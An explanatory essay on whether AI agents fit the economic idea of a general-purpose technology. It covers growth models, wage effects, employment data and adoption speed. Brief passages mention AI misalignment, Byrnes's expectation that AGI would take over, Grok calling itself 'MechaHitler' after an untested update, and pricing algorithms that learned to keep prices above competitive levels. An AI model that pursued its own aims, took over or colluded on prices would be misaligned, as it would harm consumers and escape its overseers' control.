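# Is AI a General-Purpose Technology if It Acts as an Agent?

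## What is a general-purpose technology, and does the idea assume a passive tool?

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving, and makes its users more productive at inventing. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, a Brookings Institution working paper, puts generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in the same class as the electric dynamo. Critics object that the label suggests a machine that people put to use. A steam engine does nothing until someone connects it to a machine such as a loom, whereas an AI agent may do the work itself, decide what else to do, and pursue something nobody asked for. If so, the history of engines and dynamos could be a poor guide to AI. How far the objection holds depends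 on the economists' assumptions, most of which they wrote as equations.

### Tools and AI agents

The word "agent" has no single agreed meaning. Economists use it for any decision-maker, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that computer scientists have used it in conflicting ways since the 1970s. Leading AI companies also define it differently. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of software. Lassiter and Bent build on a framework that treats agency as a matter of degree, which is the sensible approach here.

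AI systems range from tools to agents. A tool produces an output when a person asks and leaves the decisions and actions to that person. An agent takes an objective, then chooses and carries out many steps toward it with little supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels in between, based on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

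They follow one office task along the range. A user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. As an operator, she plans and does the work herself, while the system suggests search terms, summarizes a report when she asks, and completes lines of her code. As a consultant, she approves the system's plan, answers its questions about which studies to read closely, and comments on the document it writes. As an observer, she makes the request and watches as the system decides what to read and which data to trust, then delivers the report.

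Feng and colleagues keep the request, the AI model and the software it can use the same at every level of autonomy, because they regard autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. "Tool" and "AI agent" therefore describe how a model is set up as much as the technology itself, and the same model can serve as both.

Systems at the agent end of the range are already in commercial use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 deployed systems that work autonomously, pursue complex goals, act directly on their surroundings and handle loosely specified tasks. According to the index's *Further Details* page, browser agents operated at the top two of the five levels at the end of 2025. Systems for business workflows operated at the bottom two levels during design and the top three once in use.

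### What Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant

The concept comes from two economists, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They start from the idea that such a technology performs a generic function central to many products and processes, such as rotary motion for the steam engine and binary logic for semiconductors. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey dispute the steam example in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They side with historians who object that early steam engines produced back-and-forth motion, which people had known for centuries how to convert into rotation. They drop the generic function from their own definition, partly to avoid arguing over what it is in each case.

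The features that have lasted better are pervasiveness, continuing improvement in the technology itself, and complementary invention. Pervasiveness means that many different industries use the technology. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then into radios, televisions and computers, and eventually into cars and aircraft. The industries that make these products all buy transistors but have little else in common. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call each such industry an application sector. Complementary invention is the feature most important to the theory. It refers to the new products, processes and forms of organization that users must devise before the technology brings large gains. Electric motors, for example, brought factories large gains only after owners rebuilt the factories around them.

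Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, observe that most technologies have each of these features to some degree, so the features don't sharply separate general-purpose technologies from others. They compared the two strongest candidates and found that electricity had spread more evenly across industries, while information technology had improved faster and led to more invention.

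### The model, and why innovation comes "too little, too late"

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg begin with a one-period game between a single supplier of the technology and its application sectors. The technology has a price *w* and a quality *z*. (Economists usually keep *w* for wages, but here it is only the price of the input.) Each application sector *a* has a technological level of its own, *T*ₐ. If the input is a microprocessor, *z* covers things like its clock speed and number of transistors, and *T*ₐ is the performance of the finished computer. The sector chooses *T*ₐ to make this as large as possible:

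πᵃ(*w*, *z*, *T*ₐ) − *C*ᵃ(*T*ₐ)

Here πᵃ is what the sector earns before research costs, and *C*ᵃ is the cost of the research needed to reach *T*ₐ. The crucial assumption is that the cross-derivative ∂²πᵃ/∂*z*∂*T*ₐ is positive whenever the sector buys the technology, which means that a sector's own advances are worth more to it when the input is better. Each sector therefore invents more as *z* rises, so its reaction function *T*ₐ = *R*ᵃ(*z*, *w*) slopes upward.

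The supplier faces the reverse problem of choosing *z* given the levels of all the application sectors. It makes each unit at a constant cost *c*, earns (*w* − *c*) on every unit sold, and pays *C*ᵍ(*z*) for research. More advanced users buy more, so the supplier's best *z* rises with the sectors' levels: *z* = *R*ᵍ(*T*, *c*), where *T* lists every *T*ₐ. For example, better chips lead computer makers to improve their computers, which leads chip makers to improve their chips further.

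An equilibrium is a set of levels at which nobody wants to change only their own level. There may be several, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg take the best one. They compare it with the choice of an imaginary planner who sets the price at cost and maximizes total payoffs net of research spending. In Proposition 1, they show that the planner would choose a higher *z* and a higher *T*ₐ in every sector, and that the technology would reach more sectors. The proof needs an extra assumption, roughly that the supplier's share of the gains does not grow as quality rises, which they defend as plausible rather than certain.

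Part of the shortfall arises between supplier and user, because the supplier can recover its research costs only by charging more than *c*, and any price above *c* weakens the user's reason to invent. Changing the pricing rule doesn't help, since a price of *c* leaves the supplier with no return on its research, and charging each buyer the full value leaves buyers with no return on theirs.

The rest arises among the users. When a carmaker puts better electronics in its cars, it buys more chips. This encourages chip research that also benefits the makers of hearing aids, who don't pay the carmaker for it. Large and demanding customers can partly make up for this. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department was willing to pay for components well beyond what existed, and the Bell System and IBM played a similar role.

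That explains "too little". "Too late" comes from a version of the model in which the two sides take turns, each building on the other's latest generation. A discount factor δ represents how well each side can foresee what the other will develop. At δ = 0, each side acts as if the other will develop nothing new, which gives the one-period result again. A higher δ makes each step larger and raises the level that both sides finally reach. For example, makers of personal computers knew that Intel's next chip was due in late 1992 with at least twice the performance of the current one, so they could start designing for it early. Suppliers and users who deal at arm's length and don't share their plans lose that head start.

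Here is an extreme, invented example of the incentive problem. A supplier can upgrade its technology and a user can redesign its factory, each at a cost of 7.5. The upgrade alone yields 4, the redesign alone yields 2, and both together yield 16. The two parties split the total yield equally, and each pays its own cost.

| Supplier | User | Total yield | Supplier's net gain | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
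| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upgrades | Holds back | 4 | −5.5 | 2 |
| Holds back | Redesigns | 2 | 1 | −6.5 |
| Upgrades | Redesigns | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two inventions are complementary because the redesign is worth 2 without the upgrade and 12 with it. Doing both costs 15 and yields 16, an overall gain of 1. But if the supplier upgrades, the user nets 2 by not redesigning and only 0.5 by redesigning. If the user redesigns, the supplier nets 1 by not upgrading and only 0.5 by upgrading. Either would lose money by investing alone, so neither invests. A binding contract would solve the problem, though Bresnahan and Trajtenberg doubt that such contracts are easy to enforce when nobody can forecast the technology well. In their model, the parties choose how much to invest rather than whether to, so the typical result is too little invention rather than none.

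### Where the passive tool is, and where it isn't

The complaint that the theory assumes a passive tool combines three assumptions: that human labor stays necessary, that people and firms do the complementary inventing, and that the technology has no aims. Each can be false without the others being false, and they play very different roles in the theory.

The idea hardly assumes labor. For Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, an application sector is an actual or potential buyer of the technology that can profit from its own research and earns more as the technology improves. This definition doesn't require workers, so a sector that dismissed its entire staff could still qualify. Their examples include machines taking over manual jobs such as sewing and polishing. Their equations contain no wage or quantity of labor, and the markets for a sector's other inputs stay in the background, so labor can matter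 only through πᵃ.

Later definitions are the same on this point. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, again requires wide use, continuing improvement and complementary innovation. Bekar and colleagues list six characteristics, including the absence of close substitutes for the technology, not for workers. Labor does appear in some later growth models. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994) model each new technology as bringing a period of slow or falling output, while complementary inputs accumulate, before growth picks up. They extend the model to include skilled and unskilled workers and track their relative wages.

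The definition therefore does not imply that human work will continue, although some critics read that into it. But because the theory leaves out labor, it also gives defenders no reason to expect that workers will gain from AI. Bresnahan treated the question as empirical. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he found that the large commercial uses of AI up to then had not replaced people with machines task by task, but he expected whole production systems to shift slowly toward using less labor.

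The assumption about inventing has a much firmer basis. The user's choice of *T*ₐ is half of the model, and without it there is no gap between supplier and user to explain. Bresnahan also thought AI fell short on this point. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, he argues that the early commercial uses were narrow but extremely profitable, and that they succeeded where firms did not first need a digital transformation, the rebuilding of their operations around software and data. Wider use would require new innovations, and every path he examined includes such a transformation as a key step.

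He put figures on this at an August 2024 panel, transcribed in *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Technology Policy Institute, 2025). He said that a couple of dozen companies had stunning applications, that about 6% of American firms had an application that management knew of, and that elsewhere an employee might be experimenting with a language model. He was largely judging AI as a tool, since 24 of the 30 systems in the AI Agent Index came out, or gained major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025. The model doesn't specify who does a sector's inventing, so engineers, consultants and AI agents would all enter through the research cost *C*ᵃ.

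The original text supports the critics' claim that the idea assumes a technology without aims of its own. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's game, the supplier and the application sectors maximize payoffs, while the technology is represented by a price, *w*, and a quality, *z*. To include misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended, the game would need another player with its own payoff function. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had no reason to defend the assumption in 1992, when nobody worried that a microprocessor might have its own aims. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it openly in their normal technology thesis, which holds that AI is and should remain a tool under human control.

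## Do AI agents replace human labor or make it more valuable?

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg left workers out of their equations, so predictions about jobs and wages must come from other models. AI substitutes for labor when it lowers demand for human work and complements labor when it raises that demand. Predictions differ largely because some economists treat AI as making each worker more productive, while others treat it as extra workers.

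### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modeled both cases for RAND, an American research organization. In Tool World, AI only assists people, and the economy's output is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*A* · *L*)¹⁻ᵅ

*Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is the number of human workers. *A* is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. AI enters this equation only through *A*, by helping human researchers find new ideas.

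In Agent World, AI systems also do research and ordinary work on their own:

*Y* = *K*ᵅ[*A* · (*L* + ω*L*ₐᵢ)]¹⁻ᵅ

*L*ₐᵢ is the number of AI workers, and ω is the number of human workers each is worth. Sytsma tries values of ω from 1 to 10. The number of AI workers depends on how much computing hardware the economy has built and how much of it one AI worker needs.

The two equations can give the same output but very different wages. If α is one-third (Sytsma uses 0.35), capital is fixed, and AI doubles effective labor (everything inside the outer brackets), output rises by about 59% under both equations (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). Labor as a whole still earns two-thirds of output. If AI doubles *A*, the same number of people share that income, so wages also rise by 59%. If AI doubles the number of workers, half of labor's income goes to the owners of the AI, and each human worker earns 21% less than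 before (1.59 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.79).

| What AI doubles | Capital | Output | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of each worker | Fixed | +59% | +59% |
| Productivity of each worker | Doubles | +100% | +100% |
| Number of workers | Fixed | +59% | −21% |
| Number of workers | Doubles | +100% | No change |

The wage cut may not last. Extra workers make capital more profitable, which encourages investment, and once capital has doubled too, wages return to their old level. For wages to rise above that level, *A* has to grow or capital has to grow faster than the combined workforce. *A* tends to grow faster in Agent World because AI agents join the research workforce, so we can't tell from the equations alone whether people end up better or worse off.

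Sytsma's published results concern growth. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, with uncertain quantities drawn at random for each run, Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a minority of runs with explosive growth raise that average. The median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, would compound to a ratio of only about 1.7. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by a small margin, when the AI agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

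Agent World's advantage mostly follows from the setup, because it can manufacture workers while Tool World has to wait for its population to grow. Sytsma calls this advantage unsurprising. The key assumption is that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, so enough of them can do anything a human workforce does, and a shortage of people never holds back output. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if people and AI agents complemented each other. The simulations also assume that developers have solved misalignment and that the economy adjusts without transition costs, such as long unemployment or a political backlash. The number of AI workers that a unit of hardware can support best predicted the gap between the two worlds. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and drew it from a range whose top value is a thousand times its bottom value. The results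 therefore give a rough upper limit on the gains from substitution, but they aren't evidence about whether substitution will happen.

### Is AGI labor or capital?

Sytsma's AI workers do the job of labor, but companies build them like capital. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this combination misleads economists. He is discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do nearly all the work a capable adult can. He counts the chips, the electricity and the remote-controlled robots it would need for physical jobs as part of AGI.

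AGI would resemble labor in that it could learn a new trade or found a company without anyone designing a use for it, but it would also resemble capital because factories could make more of it at a falling cost. Byrnes argues that if a trillion hammers appeared in a town, most would be worthless because the town needs only so many, but a trillion AGI systems could keep finding things to do, as growing human populations have.

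Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, turns this into a trilemma. Each of these three principles has a long historical record behind it:

- **Labor finds new uses.** When the population grows, wages may dip, but people eventually find other productive work and labor keeps its value.
- **Manufactured goods get cheaper.** When demand for a product grows, producers expand and learn, and its price eventually falls.
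- **Growth stays modest.** The world economy has never come close to growing by more than 100% a year for any length of time.

For AGI, the first principle implies a high price and the second a low one. Manufacturers can profit by making more AGI if the price is high, and businesses can profit by using more of it if the price is low. Either way, the quantity of AGI keeps growing, and Byrnes sees nothing that would stop it before the growth becomes explosive, so he gives up the third principle. Human workers would have to compete with the price of AGI. Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, which would push wages for the same work below what a person needs to buy food. This analysis sets aside his main expectation, that AGI would take over.

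Commenters on the post raised several economic objections. One asked what units the price is in. If the economy grows enormously, a chip can cost a shrinking fraction of total output while its work stays just as valuable. Another argued that wages could fall by some measures while manufactured goods got cheaper even faster, leaving ordinary people living in luxury by today's standards. These are good points about prices, but the second commenter assumed explosive growth, so the argument doesn't show that the third principle holds.

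Another objection was that there is no single market for labor. AI might become cheap in one field and stay expensive in another, and displaced people might move to worse jobs or better ones. Average wages could then be misleading, as they were during the Covid pandemic, when average hourly earnings jumped because the mix of jobs still being done had changed. Readers also pointed to work that people might reserve for humans. Computers are unbeatable at chess, but the tournaments that draw attention are between humans, and the law requires human jurors. Byrnes replied that such jobs alone can't support everyone. If people sell services only to one another and buy everything else from AI, their collective wealth shrinks unless they also own capital or receive transfers.

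Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a formal model to reach a less drastic conclusion about wages. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, with energy production and logistics as likely examples. Once AGI can do all such work and computing power is plentiful, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an accountant would tie up computing power that could otherwise produce $50,000 of output a year, the accountant can earn at most $50,000 a year, however rich the economy becomes. People still have jobs in this model, but their wages stop growing while output rises with computing power, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Whether they can live on those wages depends on how much computing power a human job takes, an amount Byrnes guesses is small.

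### Weak links

Restrepo describes an economy in which AI can already do everything essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, focus on the long period before AI reaches that point. In their model, machines can fully replace people in a given task, but tasks complement one another, so output depends on the slowest ones, which they call "weak links".

How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.5. For an economy with two equally weighted halves, in which people do *X*₁ of one kind of work and *X*₂ of the other, output is then

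*Y* = 1 ÷ (½ · 1/*X*₁ + ½ · 1/*X*₂)

When both amounts are 1, output is also 1. If AI then makes the first half free and unlimited, 1/*X*₁ falls to zero, but output only doubles because labor in the other half is unchanged. A tenfold increase in *X*₁ achieves most of that gain, raising output by 82%.

In the same example, AI could both replace labor and make it more valuable. If the displaced workers move to the remaining half of the work and do that work equally well, *X*₂ doubles and output quadruples. The automated work costs nothing, so all the income goes to workers, and wages quadruple too. The displaced workers share in that gain only if they can move.

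Jones and Tonetti have some evidence for their elasticity. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor typically find values around 0.5. Computing has also become much cheaper and more abundant, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

They therefore expect automation to raise output slowly, to 4% above its steady-growth path by 2040 and 19% by 2060, although growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year. In one version of the very long run, machines take over every task and growth explodes. In another, a few tasks remain human forever and labor's share of income rises to 100%. Output is much the same in both for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from slow growth in the coming decades which version we are in.

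The forecast has two weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, and they label the draft very preliminary partly for that reason. They also calibrate the forecast to past automation, which mostly took over one task at a time. An AI agent that can learn the next task as soon as it finishes the last might remove weak links much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect production to keep depending on people to specify what AI should do and oversee how it does it. They predict that these tasks will make up a growing share of human work. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, after which factory workers increasingly operated and monitored machines instead of making things by hand. They think market forces will drive the change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense.

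That seems plausible for work in which mistakes have serious consequences, but it leaves open how many people the work will need. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to oversee them, which eliminates three of the four jobs. Total employment stays level only if cheaper service brings in enough extra business or creates other work. Narayanan and Kapoor also list AI systems that check other AI systems as a promising method of control, and these would reduce the need for human overseers.

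### What AI can do when companies delegate work

Tawil describes a randomized trial at Procter & Gamble in which employees worked on real product-innovation problems. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. The company could use this result to develop more products with the same staff or the same products with fewer people. Using AI only as a tool, as in this trial, therefore doesn't guarantee that it complements labor.

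Delegation has produced much more uneven results. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that matter most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. On a subset of 220, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time. Scale AI's Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects like those on Upwork, many of which would take a person several days. By March 2026, the best system had completed only 4.17% of them to a professional standard.

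Differences between the tasks help explain the gap. A GDPval task is comparatively short and ends in one piece of work for the judges to compare, whereas a freelance project can fail at any of its many steps, which is the weak-link problem within a single job. Both scores are nine months old and newer models have since come out, so the 4.17% in particular is a poor guide to what AI agents can do now. Even a perfect score would show only that substitution is possible, not what the AI costs to run and supervise or whether customers would buy more if prices fell.

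### What the employment data show

Employment studies look at what companies have done, but they can't easily separate AI's effects from those of other causes. The best-known evidence comes from Stanford researchers who compared workers by age and by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Their November 2025 preprint, which Tawil cites, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% in relative terms since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, with no such change for older workers or less exposed occupations. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab puts the shortfall at about 19%.

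We would expect this pattern if AI were taking over the simpler tasks that companies give to beginners. But a relative decline compares groups of workers, so it can't show whether total employment fell. Some of the missing beginners may have found work in other occupations. Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer used it as an assistant or handed the work to an AI agent.

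Layoff counts are more direct. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only cuts that companies attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and jobs that nobody refills, which is how beginners would usually lose out. It can also overstate AI's effect, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

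Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI have also swung widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI agents didn't become less capable over those five months, so the swing probably reflects when companies choose to announce cuts and how they explain them.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These jobs come from building AI's hardware and end when the buildings are finished, so they are not evidence of complementarity, which would mean that using AI raises the demand for human work. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore does not show that AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

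Economy-wide data include the jobs that AI creates as well as those it removes, but so far any effect is too small to stand out. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. One weak month means little, though, because monthly changes earlier in the year ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000. One economist quoted in that article took the jobs report as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire.

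These figures rule out mass replacement of workers so far, but they are compatible with substitution in a few fields. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman found effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Goldman has since named marketing, graphic design and customer service among the affected fields. Only about a quarter of US workplaces use AI, so the data can't yet show what would happen if most workplaces delegated work to AI agents.

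Some of AI's effect on employment may also be delayed. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers, but he finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, layoffs could stay low while the economy grows and then rise sharply in the next recession, even if AI itself has barely changed.

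## Will AI agents spread faster than electricity did?

How soon AI agents affect most jobs depends on how soon companies delegate work to them. Earlier general-purpose technologies were slow to raise productivity. Edison opened New York's Pearl Street generating station in 1882, but electricity did little for American factories' productivity until about 1920. Economists who expect AI to take a similar course usually rely on the economic historian Paul David's explanation of that delay.

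### Why electricity took four decades

Factories that ran on steam or water carried power to their machines through heavy shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they kept much of this equipment and used each motor to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that once the overhead shafts were gone, factories no longer needed heavy walls to support them. Owners could build single-story factories, line up machines in the order of the work, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

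Few owners rebuilt early, because their old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $75,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $60,000 plus $20,000 a year for the new building. The owner saves $5,000 a year by keeping the old factory. A newcomer who has to pay for a building either way would choose electricity, at $80,000 instead of $95,000. A better technology can therefore spread only as fast as old factories wear out and new ones go up.

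Factories also had to wait for cheap power. Electricity rates fell sharply after about 1914, as utilities were no longer regulated by individual towns and built large regional networks. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of capital and labor had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but in the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

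David and Wright attribute the productivity gains to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Manufacturers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Electricity's forty-year delay depended on laws, wages and power prices as well as on the motor, so it can't serve as a timetable for AI.

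David's more general point could still apply. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he argues that a general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, organizations and regulations, which typically take decades to put in place. Baily, Byrne and colleagues note in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) that computing's productivity surge also came late, some fifty years after the key advances of the 1940s.

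### Why AI agents might be faster

AI agents may require companies to rebuild much less than electricity did. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. A company can give such a system the same software and written instructions as a new employee and leave everything else as it is.

AI agents might also do the complementary inventing. An AI agent can write the software that a new way of working requires, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, this would lower the research cost *C*ᵃ in many application sectors at once. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research more efficient.

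Cheaper inventing would change the incentives in the earlier example, where a supplier and a user each faced a cost of 7.5 and neither invested. If AI agents cut both costs to 5, each party would net 3 when both invest, more than the 1 or 2 either could get by free-riding on the other's investment. But the supplier would still lose 3 by investing alone, and the user would lose 4, so they would still have to coordinate.

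The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and notes that this use mostly bypassed their institutions. It also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its operators took it offline only briefly, and millions of people went on using it.

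In the forecasters' scenario, AI laboratories, governments and the military are the most important adopters. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and already use their own models. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to become self-reinforcing within two to ten years, which would produce systems that could remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories.

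### Speed limits

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

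Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so an AI agent can't learn it from manuals. A system that has learned how one company works may have to start again at the next. Privacy rules and companies' reluctance to share data slow this learning further.

Errors that developers miss in testing add to the delay. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

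The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI is slow because it learns inefficiently from data, and this could improve. That is a good answer to the claim that learning must take decades, but it is less helpful on testing. Epic's error was discovered only in real use, and a system that learned faster would still need hospital trials before doctors had good reason to trust it.

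The two sides also disagree about how to measure adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey that found 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The forecasters answer that a single session can matter a lot if an official uses it to set tariffs. Work hours are a reasonable guide to how much ordinary work AI has taken on, though a poor measure of its influence over such decisions.

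### AI agents in markets

Most of this debate concerns AI in production. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents can also take part in markets by searching for products, buying them, setting prices and bargaining. The results then depend on what other buyers and sellers do. In experiments, for example, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is some evidence of this at German gasoline stations.

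Acting on people's behalf might help AI agents spread, since one person can use a shopping agent without reorganizing a company. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first in markets where people already rely on human agents, such as real estate and job search. But the other party still has to be willing to deal with the AI agent.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, makes that willingness the hardest of five hurdles. In rising order of difficulty, a company must:

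1. explain the task to the AI agent;
2. ensure that it tries to do the task;
3. check that the plan still works once other people and AI agents respond;
4. get it the information and help it needs;
5. persuade partners, customers and regulators to let it act.

Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that engineers will solve the first two problems. He then imagines a carmaker whose AI agent negotiates with suppliers. Employees may hide information from the agent because its choices affect their careers. The agent could write a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than anyone can understand, but somebody has to sign it and accept liability.

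Bryan's historical comparison is a farmer in 1885, who could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a car for driving to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered far more, but a tractor was of little use without suitable plows, local dealers, mechanics and larger farms. Rural electricity needed new financial bodies, power grids and national standards. He expects AI agents to need similar changes in organizations and law, such as a reliable way to tie an agent's orders to an owner.

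He also points out that a worker can try a chatbot alone, whereas a company often has to change its rules before an AI agent can do its most valuable work. This weakens the forecasters' evidence, because the doctors who consulted ChatGPT still made the decisions themselves. Their example shows how fast a tool can spread, but delegation may spread more slowly.

Competition could speed up adoption. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* that established companies prefer to automate steps in their existing processes because rebuilding is expensive and puts short-term revenue at risk. A new company has no old processes to protect, like the newcomer choosing between steam and electricity, though it usually has less money to invest. If one succeeds with processes built around AI agents, its rivals will have to follow. This supports the view that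 aggressive adopters determine how fast agents spread, at least in industries that newcomers can easily enter.

### Use and productivity in 2026

Surveys show that AI has spread widely but most people don't use it intensively. Baily and colleagues cite Census Bureau data showing that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey put the figure at 88% in November 2025, but large corporations were heavily represented. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, and 13% used it daily. These figures cover every kind of AI, so the share who delegate whole tasks to AI agents must be smaller.

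AI agents can save a lot of time on individual tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) uses data from the AI company Perplexity to compare its AI agent, Computer, with its search assistant. The data included 10,000 pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the assistant. The researchers estimate that the average task would take a person 269 minutes with the assistant and 36 minutes with Computer. The 269-minute figure relies on estimates of how long people would need for the remaining work, and one of the study's two corresponding authors works at Perplexity.

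Much of such a gain can disappear before it reaches customers. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also summarizes research by Demirer and colleagues on more than 100,000 software developers, which found that autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. This fits the idea of weak links, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. Even so, 30% more releases would be a large gain, though software is a field where AI agents face few legal or physical barriers.

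Productivity across the economy has also improved, though not necessarily because of AI. Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, finds that US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. If that lasted a decade, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, and at a time when people were also starting more businesses and switching jobs more often. Sectors that use more AI have improved more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

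Electricity's history also suggests caution in interpreting productivity figures. When a company pays employees to redesign its operations around AI, official statistics count their wages as a cost but don't count the new design as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson warns that the first phase can last more than a decade. Weak productivity figures therefore can't establish whether AI has failed to deliver or has produced gains that the statistics miss.

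### Research inside AI laboratories

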